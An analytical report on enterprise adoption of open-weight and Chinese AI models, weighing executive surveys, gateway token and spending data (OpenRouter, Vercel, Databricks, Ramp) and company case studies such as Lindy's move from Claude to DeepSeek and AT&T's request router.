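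Over a third of these executives preferred closed models, a larger share than in March 2024. Their reasons were that closed models were improving quickly, their companies had few AI specialists, and they trusted the closed vendors with their data. About 80% were comfortable dealing directly with a model's developer, up from about 40% in March 2024. The executives also said that the full costs of open and closed models were converging, and that closed models' better abilities justified any remaining extra cost. The published results include no question about Chinese models.

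In the 2025 edition of its survey, a16z found that larger companies used open models such as Llama and Mistral more than smaller companies did. It gave data security and compliance as reasons, since a company could run those models on its own premises. A year later, executives named data security as a reason to prefer closed models. Both answers make sense, because some companies feel safest when their data never leaves the building and others when a large vendor has signed a contract to protect it. A respondent who cites "data security" could mean either, so the answer doesn't show whether they would accept a Chinese model on their own servers.

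The two investors also disagree about who leads the market. Menlo gives Anthropic 40% of companies' spending and OpenAI 27%, while Wang and colleagues at a16z give OpenAI about 56%. Each firm found that the company it had invested in was ahead. This needn't involve bad faith, because a16z surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding startups, which spend heavily on Claude. But it does show how much the choice of respondents can change such estimates. The gap of about 29 points between the two OpenAI figures is many times the share that Menlo gives to all Chinese models together.

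Gartner expects half of the world's enterprises to include Chinese models in their AI portfolios by 2027, up from 5% in 2025, according to *Gartner* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. The article gives no method for the forecast. A company that uses Qwen for one small task and Claude for everything else would count as including Chinese models. Fay Fei, the Gartner analyst quoted, adds that strong models don't necessarily produce reliable business results.

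| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Interest of those behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla and SlashData, May 2026 | 1,494 developers worldwide | 79% use open models | Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI |
| Amplify Partners, 2026 | Over 1,000 AI engineers | 45% use open-weight models | Investor; Vercel, a partner, runs a gateway |
| Tunguz, 2025 | Technical teams with AI in production | 70% use open models | Investor |
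| McKinsey, 2025 | Over 700 technology leaders and developers | 63% of organisations use an open model | Done with Mozilla |
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | 495 American decision-makers | Open models 11% of usage, Chinese ones 1% | Invests in Anthropic and OpenRouter |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Over a third prefer closed models | Invests in OpenAI |

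### What buyers and advisers tell interviewers

In August, soon after Kimi K3 came out, Kulp (2026) interviewed executives for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. Fitz Nowlan, who runs AI and architecture at the software company SmartBear, was testing where open-weight models made financial sense and planned to send them some of the company's prompts if they did. Nowlan also liked their faster replies and thought their suppliers were less likely than a big American laboratory to become competitors.

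SmartBear had spent about a year and a half exploring what AI could do for its products without worrying much about cost. It began looking for savings once it had features worth selling for years. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that itself publishes open models, told Kulp that the two groups most interested in open models are companies at that stage and regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals, which want to keep data on their own machines. If Beltagy is right, some companies don't use open models because they haven't yet reached the point where the savings justify the effort.

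Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, said open-weight models were one of the top three subjects that clients raise, because their token bills have shot up. But on actual use, he said, "I don't see it at scale at this point". PwC mostly advises large companies, and his account is consistent with Menlo's low figure. It also suggests that by the summer of 2026 many large companies were at least thinking about these models.

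The clearest comment on Chinese models came from Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of Tanium, which sells security and systems-management software. Kaur was evaluating Inkling, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, and had found it as good as closed models on some tasks. Kaur said that Chinese models tend to perform better, but was unsure whether Tanium would want to offer them to its customers. Kaur's hesitation was about what other people might think of the models. Nowlan was less worried about their political slant. SmartBear would use a model only to pick which tool to call next, which gives it little chance to express a political view.

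Advisers disagree about the risk, partly because they are considering different ways of using the models. In *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026), Snehal Antani, who runs the security firm Horizon3.ai, warns that startups adopting these models expose their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance. That risk applies to using a Chinese developer's own API, but not to running a model on the buyer's own machines. Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a locally hosted Chinese model as a way to keep data in the company, and expects companies to use an open model for one task and Claude for another.

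Journalists look for people with something to report, so these interviews come mostly from companies already testing open-weight models. They are good evidence of what companies consider when evaluating these models, but they don't reliably show how many companies are doing so.

### Labelling the same model Chinese or American

An experiment can isolate the effect of a country's name by showing people the same product under different labels. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) report the closest such experiment for language models in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of American adults matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 403 passed all the attention checks. Each person read about a new model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, and rated how much they trusted it. They then argued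 with it for three rounds about government surveillance or social media. Both models were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the person's opinion.

People changed their minds substantially, and the label made no detectable difference to how much they did, or to how often they conceded a point or argued back. The only reliable effect was that, before the conversation started, people had less "human-like" trust in the model labeled Chinese, meaning trust in its good intentions and integrity. Their trust in its ability to do the job was the same. With about 200 people per label, a simple comparison is statistically significant only if the difference is at least about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the gap in human-like trust was probably at least that large.

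The split between the two kinds of trust is the result most relevant to purchasing. It resembles what Klein and colleagues found among consumers in Nanjing, and an executive who thinks Kimi is excellent and still doesn't want it near customer data would fit the same pattern. But the participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes with a free chatbot from an invented company. They had no budget, no data to protect and no manager to answer to, and they did not have to choose between two products.

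Studies of real products can't separate the effect of a country-of-origin label from other differences between the products. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) compares Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which also differ in quality, language and ease of access in China. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) groups app-store reviews by subject. One group of 253 reviews dealt with language, trust and DeepSeek's Chinese origin, and 47% of them were negative. The reviewers had already installed the app they reviewed, and few of them buy software for a company.

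No experiment on company buyers seems to have been published, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show purchasing managers the same description of a model, with the same price and test scores, and vary only the developer's country and the host's country. If managers rejected a Chinese model hosted in the United States nearly as often as one hosted in China, they would be objecting to the model's origin, and changing the host wouldn't remove the objection. Detecting a ten-point difference in how often managers picked the model would take nearly 400 managers per version, which would be expensive, but the firms that already run these surveys could afford it.

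### What a stated reason is worth

Surveys can overstate how often security or compliance keeps companies from using Chinese models, because people give a reason even if they have never thought about the question. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies without a Chinese model, 60 never considered one, 25 tested one and turned it down, and 15 have a customer contract that forbids it. Asked for their reason, all 15 of the barred companies choose "security or compliance", and so do 10 of the 25 that ran tests. Another 20, from the 60 that never considered a model, choose it because it sounds responsible. The survey result is that 45% avoid Chinese models over security or compliance, although that was the deciding reason for only 25%.

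The published surveys can't rule this out. Doing so would require asking whether respondents had heard of a particular model and whether their company had shortlisted or tested it, and only then asking for a reason. No published survey reports answers to such a sequence of questions for Chinese models. Many companies may never get as far as a shortlist, since most in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had upgraded with their existing vendor. But 81% of the executives surveyed by Wang and colleagues used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Large companies therefore do look around, though perhaps only among familiar American vendors.

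Survey answers about use can also be wrong. Sataua notes that few companies have said publicly that they use Chinese models, and executives who prefer not to tell a newspaper may not tell a survey either. Others don't know that they use one. Most Cursor customers would have answered "no" in good faith before it became known that Cursor had built on a Moonshot model.

The reasons executives give are more convincing when they match what their companies do next. If an executive says the company rejected a Chinese model because of the risk of sending data to China, an offer of the same model on the company's existing American cloud should change the decision. If it doesn't, the company had another reason, which the executive may not have noticed or may not have wanted to share.

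## What usage and spending records show

Payment and traffic records don't depend on what buyers remember or are willing to admit. An AI gateway logs every request it forwards, and Ramp can see from card payments which AI companies its customers pay. In August 2026, Chinese open-weight models processed 56% of all tokens on Vercel's gateway, but only 3.6% of the businesses on Ramp paid a platform that offers such models.

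### OpenRouter's customers

The longest record comes from OpenRouter. *State of AI*, written by staff of OpenRouter and the investor a16z, draws on more than 100 trillion tokens and focuses mainly on the thirteen months to November 2025. The researchers could see which model each request went to and how many tokens it used, but not the text. Chinese open models' share of weekly tokens rose from a low of 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks a year later. They averaged 13% over the year, about the same as open models from other countries, while proprietary models from outside China averaged 70%.

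DeepSeek's models processed 14.4 trillion tokens over the period, more than Qwen, Llama and Mistral models combined. At first, two DeepSeek models together regularly processed over half of all open-model tokens, but by late 2025 no single open model processed more than a quarter.

These figures are weak evidence about companies. More than half of OpenRouter's traffic came from outside the United States, and the researchers were surprised by how much of it was creative roleplay, in which people write stories or act out characters with a chatbot. Because the figures count tokens, a person roleplaying at home has the same weight as a bank that uses the same number.

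Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens American companies used through OpenRouter in early 2025. From February 2026 their share was more than 30% every week, with a peak of 46%. But these companies had already chosen to buy through a gateway with hundreds of models, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI don't appear in OpenRouter's records. OpenRouter handled just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's own API handled about 8.6 trillion a day that October.

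### Token share and spend share

Vercel, an American web-hosting company, runs an AI gateway for software that is already in use and has published monthly figures from it since the spring of 2026. Its first report, *AI Gateway production index*, noted that open models were gaining ground but that customers showed no loyalty to particular developers. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the share was 36% in July and 56% in August. The German news site heise online (2026) reported on 19 October that it had passed 70% for the first time.

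Their share of the money is much smaller. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives open-weight models 8.6% of July's spending. Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives the price of its tokens relative to the gateway's average:

open-weight models: 8.6 ÷ 36 = 0.24

all other models: 91.4 ÷ 64 = 1.43

Open-weight tokens cost about a sixth as much as other tokens (0.24 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 0.17). The last column of this table shows the same ratio for the other months.

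| Month in 2026 | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Price of an open-weight token, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About a tenth |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | About a sixth |
| August | 56% | 14% | About an eighth |

The ratio rose in July because customers adopted two more expensive models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and Vercel attributes the whole rise in open-weight spending to their developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Before July, open-weight models had tripled their share of tokens but received less than 4% of spending.

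Average prices depend on what customers buy as well as on what sellers charge. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the gateway's average price per token fell 23.2% in August. The move to cheap models explains nearly all of that fall. If both groups had kept July's average prices and only their shares had changed, the average would have been 0.56 × 0.24 + 0.44 × 1.43, or about 0.76 of July's level, a fall of about 24%.

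Vercel estimates spending by valuing every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts. In its monthly shares, it counts only tokens from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serving their own models. It leaves out Qwen, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and, by its description, copies of Kimi or DeepSeek on other companies' servers.

The true open-weight share is therefore higher than Vercel's number, as Vercel points out. If Vercel applies the rule strictly, a large part of the text on its gateway goes to the Chinese developers' own services, which exposes the data to a company in China. Many of these customers either don't regard their text as sensitive or haven't thought about where it goes.

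### Which work moved

Consumer products switched models first and most extensively. Google's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% by July, while DeepSeek's rose from less than 1% to a quarter. Most of Google's loss came from personal assistants, where its share fell by more than half in one month while DeepSeek's more than tripled. One model, V4-Flash, processed nearly a fifth of the gateway's tokens.

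Business software uses more expensive models than consumer products do. In June it accounted for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending, while consumer products accounted for 43% and 26%, so a token in a business product cost about twice as much. The most expensive tokens were those used by back-office agents, which handle a company's internal administration. These agents accounted for 5% of June's tokens and 14% of its spending, nearly three times the average price per token. Anthropic received at least 72% of spending in each of three categories: back-office agents, coding agents and tools that generate apps.

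In July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens used for coding, the largest use of Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending on coding. The same team may well use both, with a cheap model reading files and Claude making the hard changes, but Vercel's totals don't show whether this happens. Vercel argues that DeepSeek and Claude Opus were never competing, because buyers first decide how good a model the task needs and then look for the cheapest one of that quality.

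Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are the first open-weight models to be used for a meaningful amount of the work that previously went only to proprietary models. A request to K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as one to K2.5, an older Kimi model, which is typical of agents working through long tasks. By the end of July, requests to K3 were as long as those to Claude Opus 4.8. Most of K3's traffic was new to Moonshot, since use of its other Kimi models fell only slightly. Vercel doesn't report where that work came from. Some may have come from Claude, since Anthropic's share of tokens fell by two percentage points in July, but Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% to 65%.

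In the two weeks after GLM-5.2 launched in June, the number of customers using it grew far faster than the number of tokens they sent, as one would expect if many teams were trying it on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. Many teams that pass over a cheaper model on this gateway have probably looked at it first.

Teams change models often. Among the thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their model mix and three in five at least a quarter. In July, 81% of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November the half-life of a model was six weeks. If that means a model loses half its traffic every six weeks, it would have about 22% left after three months.

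Customers can change models on Vercel's gateway by editing one line, yet Anthropic has received at least 61% of spending there every month since December 2025. As on OpenRouter, better quality on demanding work is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of switching, though brand could also play a part.

### What larger and more ordinary companies buy

Databricks runs its gateway for thousands of companies, so its index, updated in November 2026, reflects the typical large company better than Vercel's does. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks counts open-weight models from any country, including the United States.

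The index's chart comparing open-weight with proprietary models covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. If a customer uses the gateway to reach its own OpenAI account, those tokens count in the index's other charts but not in this one. If companies bought one more proprietary token elsewhere for every one in the chart, the open-weight share would be 30.9 ÷ (30.9 + 2 × 69.1), or 18%, rather than 30.9%. The actual number bought elsewhere is unknown and could be larger. Databricks also earns money from hosting open-weight models, and its index page links to an article making the business case for them.

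The rise is hard to dismiss because it was measured with one method over four months. Databricks' customers include companies with the legal reviews and security departments that supposedly keep Chinese models out. When these companies use a model on Databricks' servers, they are buying from a supplier they have already approved.

Ramp covers a broader set of American businesses but cannot measure open-weight use directly, so it tracks payments to model-serving platforms, which give access to many models, including open-weight ones. Nolan reports that 4.5% of businesses that spend anything on AI paid such a platform in January 2026 and 6.1% did in July. Ramp puts the August figure at 6.4%, or 3.6% of all businesses in its data. For comparison, 43.8% of all businesses paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI.

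Kharazian, Ramp's economist, thinks the platform figure overstates open-weight use, because the same platforms also sell proprietary models. It could also miss companies that run Qwen on Amazon's cloud, since they pay Amazon, and companies that run it on their own machines, since they pay nobody Ramp would recognise as a seller of models. The figure has grown steadily but modestly, by about 40% in seven months, while the open-weight share of Vercel's tokens multiplied several times.

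Businesses that adopt open-weight models almost always add them to what they already buy. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-spending businesses paid for a platform that offers open-weight models in June, and 96% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Only about 0.2% of AI-spending businesses paid for such a platform without paying either company.

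Companies are buying AI from more suppliers in general. Okta, which manages staff logins for companies, found that most of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June (Okta, 2026). Its data leave out anyone who reaches models through a gateway, a cloud provider or a model host, so they can't show whether any of the additional platforms was Chinese or open-weight.

### Why the records disagree

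Most of the gap between 6% and 56% comes from counting different things. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, each sends a billion tokens a month to proprietary models, and six also send 10 billion each to an open-weight model to sort documents or power a free chatbot. Open-weight models then process 37.5% of the tokens (60 billion of 160 billion), although only 6% of the companies use them. If each of those tokens costs a sixth as much as a proprietary one, open-weight models receive 9% of the money. The same 100 companies therefore produce shares of tokens, money and companies close to Vercel's July token share, Vercel's July spend share and Ramp's share of businesses, respectively.

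Similarly, Vercel's own data for June show that about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, counting American models and every host, while the four Chinese developers alone had 29% of the gateway's tokens. A few heavy users can therefore raise or lower the token share substantially.

The customers also differ, since developers set up gateway accounts partly to change models easily. Few of the technical leaders in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed vendor in the past year, while most large users of Vercel's gateway changed part of their mix between June and July. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the daily share on Vercel's gateway rose from 28.4% on 24 June to a record 62% on 22 August, but warns against treating one gateway as the market. Vaughan-Nichols reports that Vercel's chief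 executive, Guillermo Rauch, who has an incentive to play up the trend, also said in August that adoption by large companies was still at an early stage.

Direct contracts account for the largest share of proprietary usage missing from gateway data. When a company signs with Anthropic or buys Claude through its cloud provider, that usage doesn't pass through OpenRouter or Vercel, which inflates the open-weight share on every gateway.

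The gap in the records may be nearly as large for open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls every available measure of open-model adoption very imprecise. Amazon and Microsoft both host open models but don't publish how much customers use them. Fireworks, a specialist American host, said in early November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. Vercel said in August that its whole gateway handled tens of trillions of tokens a month, so Fireworks may process as much in a day or two as Vercel did then in a month. Fireworks chose which number to publish, and some of its customers' models are probably American, but Vercel and OpenRouter evidently handle only a small share of open-weight use. No public record covers models that companies host themselves.

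Free and discounted use also inflates token counts. A customer who runs a huge job during a promotion, such as Z.ai's in late August, may not run it again at full price. Comparing spending instead of tokens avoids some of this inflation, but not on Vercel's gateway, which counts discounted tokens at list price.

| Record | Whose use | What it measures | Newest figure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
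| OpenRouter | American companies on its gateway | Chinese models' share of tokens | Above 30% every week from February 2026 | Too high for companies in general, since direct contracts are missing |
| Vercel | Teams running live applications | Four Chinese developers' share of tokens | Above 70%, reported in October | Too high for companies in general, though it leaves out outside hosts |
| Databricks | Thousands of enterprises | All open-weight models' share of tokens on Databricks' servers | 30.9%, November | Probably too high, since proprietary tokens bought elsewhere are missing |
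| Ramp | American businesses that pay for AI | Share of them that pay a model-serving platform | 6.4%, August | Too high for platforms, too low for clouds and self-hosting |

Databricks' index is the best guide to large companies' usage. Its customers are established businesses, they can use Chinese and American models under the same contract, and the figures are recent. Open-weight models may account for between a tenth and a quarter of large companies' tokens. That range is a judgement based on the index and what it misses, and nobody has measured it. Menlo's survey put Chinese models at 1% of enterprise use a year earlier, so even the bottom of the range would be a large change. Ramp's count is a better guide to how many companies use open-weight models at all, which is still a small minority.

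### Whether proprietary vendors lost revenue

The proprietary models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell from about 96% in June to 91.4% in July, but total spending grew by 37% that month. Spending on proprietary models therefore rose by about 30% (1.37 × 91.4 ÷ 96 ≈ 1.30). Open-weight models gained share because spending on them grew even faster.

It is less clear whether spending on proprietary models rose again in August. Their share of spending fell to 86%, and the gateway's average price per token dropped by 23%, so spending on them rose only if total tokens grew by more than 38%. That is plausible, since total tokens grew by 59% in July.

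Google is the clearest loser, with its share of Vercel's tokens falling from 24% to 10.7% in July. Because total traffic on the gateway grew, the number of Google tokens fell by less, about 29%. Vercel also reports that almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek. When work moves to a model this cheap, customers keep most of the money, so the share of spending that a Chinese developer gains is a poor measure of what its rivals lose.

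Vendors also lost revenue to their own cheaper models. Claude Fable 5 accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July and 4.9% in August, after Anthropic launched Opus 5 at roughly half the cost per token. Nine in ten teams using Fable cut back, and Opus 5 was their most common replacement. Anthropic's overall share barely changed, at 64%. OpenAI also kept customers through a cheaper model. In July, GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its family, accounted for 85% of the tokens that OpenAI added on the gateway, and the average cost of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level.

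Customers with simple, high-volume work can find a cheap model at OpenAI or Google but have to leave Anthropic to get one. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs about two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while GPT-5 Nano costs a sixth of that average and DeepSeek's V4-Flash a sixteenth.

The share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic was still growing, but more slowly. It rose 1.1 percentage points in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* (2026), and about a third of a point in August. Monthly spending per employee at the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. These firms provide most of the AI laboratories' business revenue, so the drop would matter if it continued. Besides the price cuts and companies' cheaper default models, Kharazian suggests summer holidays as a cause. The top 1% is also a small group, so its average fluctuates.

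In October, Patience (2026) wrote in *Patience on AI* that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before, and argued that open-weight models can set prices without winning market share. August's price cuts and the spread of cheap American models fit that argument. Flagship model prices fit it less well. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average of everyone else's in July, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because Fable 5 returned to sale. Vercel concludes that price competition is real but happens in the part of the market where the least money is spent.

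Startups may have adopted open models more than these totals suggest. The investor Tunguz writes in *Model release exhaustion* that more startups in the firm's portfolio now begin with small, fine-tuned or open models. But Tunguz expects large companies to concentrate their spending on one or two vendors and to keep a model once it does a valuable job well.

### How American open-weight models fared

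American developers used to dominate open-weight AI, but few companies that distrust Chinese models seem to have bought American open-weight models instead. In OpenRouter's records for the year to November 2025, Meta's Llama processed 4.0 trillion tokens, OpenAI's gpt-oss models 1.7 trillion and Google's models 0.8 trillion. Together they processed less than half as many tokens as DeepSeek's models, although gpt-oss had been available for only about four months.

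*2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, July 2025) reported that a slowdown in breakthroughs from Western open-model laboratories had tempered the rise in large companies' adoption of open models, and that these companies were moving their spending to a few proprietary models.

Databricks' index suggests that the pattern continued into late 2026. It breaks down open-weight use by developer, listing Zhipu (Z.ai), DeepSeek and Moonshot separately, presumably because they are the largest, and grouping Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma under "other". Databricks' customers can get Chinese and other open-weight models under the same contract, and those that use open-weight models seem mostly to prefer the Chinese ones. That counts against aversion to Chinese models as a general explanation. Many companies may still rule out Chinese models, but if so, they are mostly buying proprietary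 ones.

The American choice has improved since October, when Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. It came too late to have much effect on these records. The next few months of Databricks' data will be a fairer test, because a company that had been avoiding Chinese models while waiting for a good American alternative would now have one.

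### Downloads and scientific papers

Hugging Face's download counts for each model, which supporters of open models often cite as a measure of popularity, are a poor measure of company use. A company might download Qwen once, copy it to a thousand machines and serve a million customers, adding one to the count, while a student's test script that downloads the same files every time it runs might add hundreds. Small models also attract more downloads than large ones because they run on ordinary computers, so the count favours developers such as Alibaba that publish many sizes. The counts also leave out companies that use Kimi through an API or a host.

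Project counts have similar problems. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that GitHub, where programmers share code, held more than 5 million AI projects by late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Luong's count of models derived from Qwen is more relevant, since each one required someone to modify a Qwen model. But anyone can publish a derived model in an afternoon, and its page doesn't show whether a business ever used it.

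Scientific papers usually name the models they use, so researchers can count those too. Scientists have reasons to choose open-weight models that a company may not share. Other people need to be able to repeat their experiments, which is harder if a proprietary model has changed or been withdrawn. Scientists also often want to study a model's internals or retrain it, which requires the weights. A high count in papers would show that Chinese models are useful for research, and it might predict which models graduates ask for when they join a company, but it wouldn't show which ones the company's purchasing department approves.

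## Companies that have adopted these models

Usage records rarely identify customers, but some companies have publicly described what they moved to an open-weight model and why. Lindy moved nearly its whole product. AT&T and Tinder sort requests so that only the hard ones go to an expensive model. Thomson Reuters and Harvey built specialised models by further training Chinese ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. AT&T and Tinder are weak evidence about Chinese models, since AT&T mostly uses American open models and Tinder hasn't named the models it uses.

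### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco startup with about 25 employees, sells an AI assistant that handles email and calendars. In June 2026 its chief executive, Flo Crivello, announced that it had moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek V4. He said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, ahead of payroll, and that DeepSeek was ten times cheaper.

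*Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, by Lindy engineer Škvorc, gives the most detailed account of the move. Kimi K2.5 did well on Lindy's existing offline tests, which replay real tasks through a new model before any customer sees it. Lindy then gave it to a small share of users, and it failed almost at once, with one user feeling that the assistant had had brain surgery overnight.

The team ran the offline tests on several candidates, including GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash, and tried the same model on different hosts. Scores varied by host, and Škvorc guesses that some hosts ran quantised copies or had faults in their serving software. V4-Flash on Atlas Cloud, an outside host, did best on Lindy's work. A program then repeatedly rewrote Lindy's prompts, keeping the changes that raised the scores, until V4-Flash roughly matched the old models. Crivello has said that an American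 company hosts the model in the United States, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*.

Lindy first gave V4-Flash to a small percentage of users, including its own staff, who report problems quickly and in detail. The team tested the model's work on live requests and tracked retention, the share of customers who keep using the product. Retention takes weeks to measure, but it also reflects people who use the assistant less without complaining. When test results and retention held up, Lindy moved the rest of the planned traffic to the model in steps.

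The "100%" in Crivello's announcement is an overstatement, because Claude Sonnet still runs when a user selects it or when a task needs a more capable model. The announcement, which Tunguz quotes, also claimed better performance on many core uses, but Škvorc claims only rough parity. In July, on the *Lindy Teammate* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Crivello himself rated V4-Flash slightly below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and said it often takes more steps to finish a job. These more modest assessments are more believable, and they are enough to justify the switch.

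Škvorc puts the saving at about 90% on the traffic that moved. List prices implied a saving of more than 95%, since before August V4-Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet. The extra steps probably explain part of the difference, as does caching, which Crivello says outside hosts do less well. Some of the old traffic had also run on Google's Gemini, which may have been cheaper than Sonnet.

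Neither man gives a total for the cost of moving. Crivello said that every major model release leads to another round of prompt rewriting, with a test budget of about $10,000, and that one engineer works full time on Lindy's testing tools. At a 90% saving, a company that spends $11,000 a month on a model would recover the test budget in about a month. Recovering the engineer's salary would take much longer. That is no obstacle for Lindy, which can save millions, but it would be for many smaller users.

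Lindy's switch may not be permanent. By July it was reconsidering DeepSeek as its default because its newest product, an assistant that joins a whole team's Slack, needs a more capable model. Crivello finds that the best open models, such as Kimi K3, are not much cheaper than Sonnet or Opus. Quite a few customers also insist on Claude, even though Lindy keeps telling them the test scores are the same. Crivello has said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices. Anthropic has since cut them, but Sonnet 5.5 still costs at least 14 times as much per token as V4.1-Flash does off peak.

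Crivello also wants the United States to ban the models his company runs on. He objects to distillation and censorship, and recalls that his product refused to answer a question about Tiananmen. He uses the models anyway because his competitors would use them. The fact that a company uses a model is therefore poor evidence that its managers trust the developer.

### Sorting requests by difficulty

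AT&T's use of AI grew from about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 to more than 45 billion in 2026. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, expected to send 25% to 40% of those tokens to open models this year and aims for 65% to 70%, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Financial Times report, reports that the share is already about 40% and that the goal is 70% within a year.

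AT&T has about 150 AI applications in live use. Austin estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to ten months, so an application built on a closed model more than a year ago should run as well on a current open one, perhaps with small changes to the prompt. Such applications use about a quarter of the company's tokens. Seven others did not need a language model, mostly because they only sort things into fixed categories, which older, cheaper software can do.

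For the rest, AT&T built a router, a program that picks a model for each request based on the models' scores on thousands of test tasks. The router also checks the cache, because a cheaper model that has to process a long conversation from the beginning can cost more than an expensive one that has already processed it. If a conversation on GPT-6.2 Sol has 200,000 tokens of history, the cached input for the next step costs about $0.02. Moving the conversation to GLM-5.2 would cost $0.28 for the first step, even though GLM-5.2 has a lower list price.

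Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, claims savings of 80% to 90% in some applications, according to Dow Jones' *AT&T Doesn't Fear the 'Token Future'*. But the models AT&T uses are mostly or entirely American. Austin named Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and Microsoft lists its own Phi-4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 among the models AT&T used to develop its telecoms models. Asked about DeepSeek and Kimi, Austin said that AT&T looks at every model but has "mostly focused on the American". 机器之心 nevertheless opens its article with AT&T, under a headline that calls China the biggest winner.

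AT&T chose American open models over Chinese ones. It may have done so out of aversion to Chinese models, or because it sells to the federal government and expects its customers to object.

Tinder has begun sending some users' requests to open-weight models, its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, told the Financial Times, according to 机器之心. In January 2026 the dating app expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July it was spending at an annual rate of $10 million. Its parent, Match Group, has also restricted staff access to the most expensive models, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Implements AI Spending Budgets for Employees*. Neither account names the open-weight models, so Tinder can't be counted as an adopter of Chinese ones.

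The clearest example of this pattern with Chinese models is Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange. In June its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote on X that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 were now the default models for all its engineers, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*又一美国科技巨头，悄然转向中国大模型*, 2026). The two models replaced Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models for routine work such as code review and document summaries. Coinbase told its critics that it runs the downloaded weights on its own servers.

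Armstrong said Coinbase's AI spending had fallen by nearly half while token use kept growing. He credited the new defaults, better caching and a router, but didn't say how much each contributed, so the Chinese models' share of the saving is unknown. Coinbase didn't lower anyone's usage limit, and 91% of its engineers had never reached theirs. That suggests many had been using expensive models for simple work because those were the defaults.

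### Building a specialised model on a Chinese base

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, launched a model called Thomson on 24 August 2026 after spending $40 million on staff and computing. Its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, told Business Insider that the model is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. A team from the company and Imperial College London first retrained Qwen over several months to remove political bias, then trained it on the company's legal, tax and news material.

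Thomson's first use is to review large sets of legal documents in CoCounsel, the company's assistant for lawyers. Nolan reports that Claude did this work before. Administrators can choose a different model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026). Hron said that CoCounsel as a whole still relies mostly on Claude.

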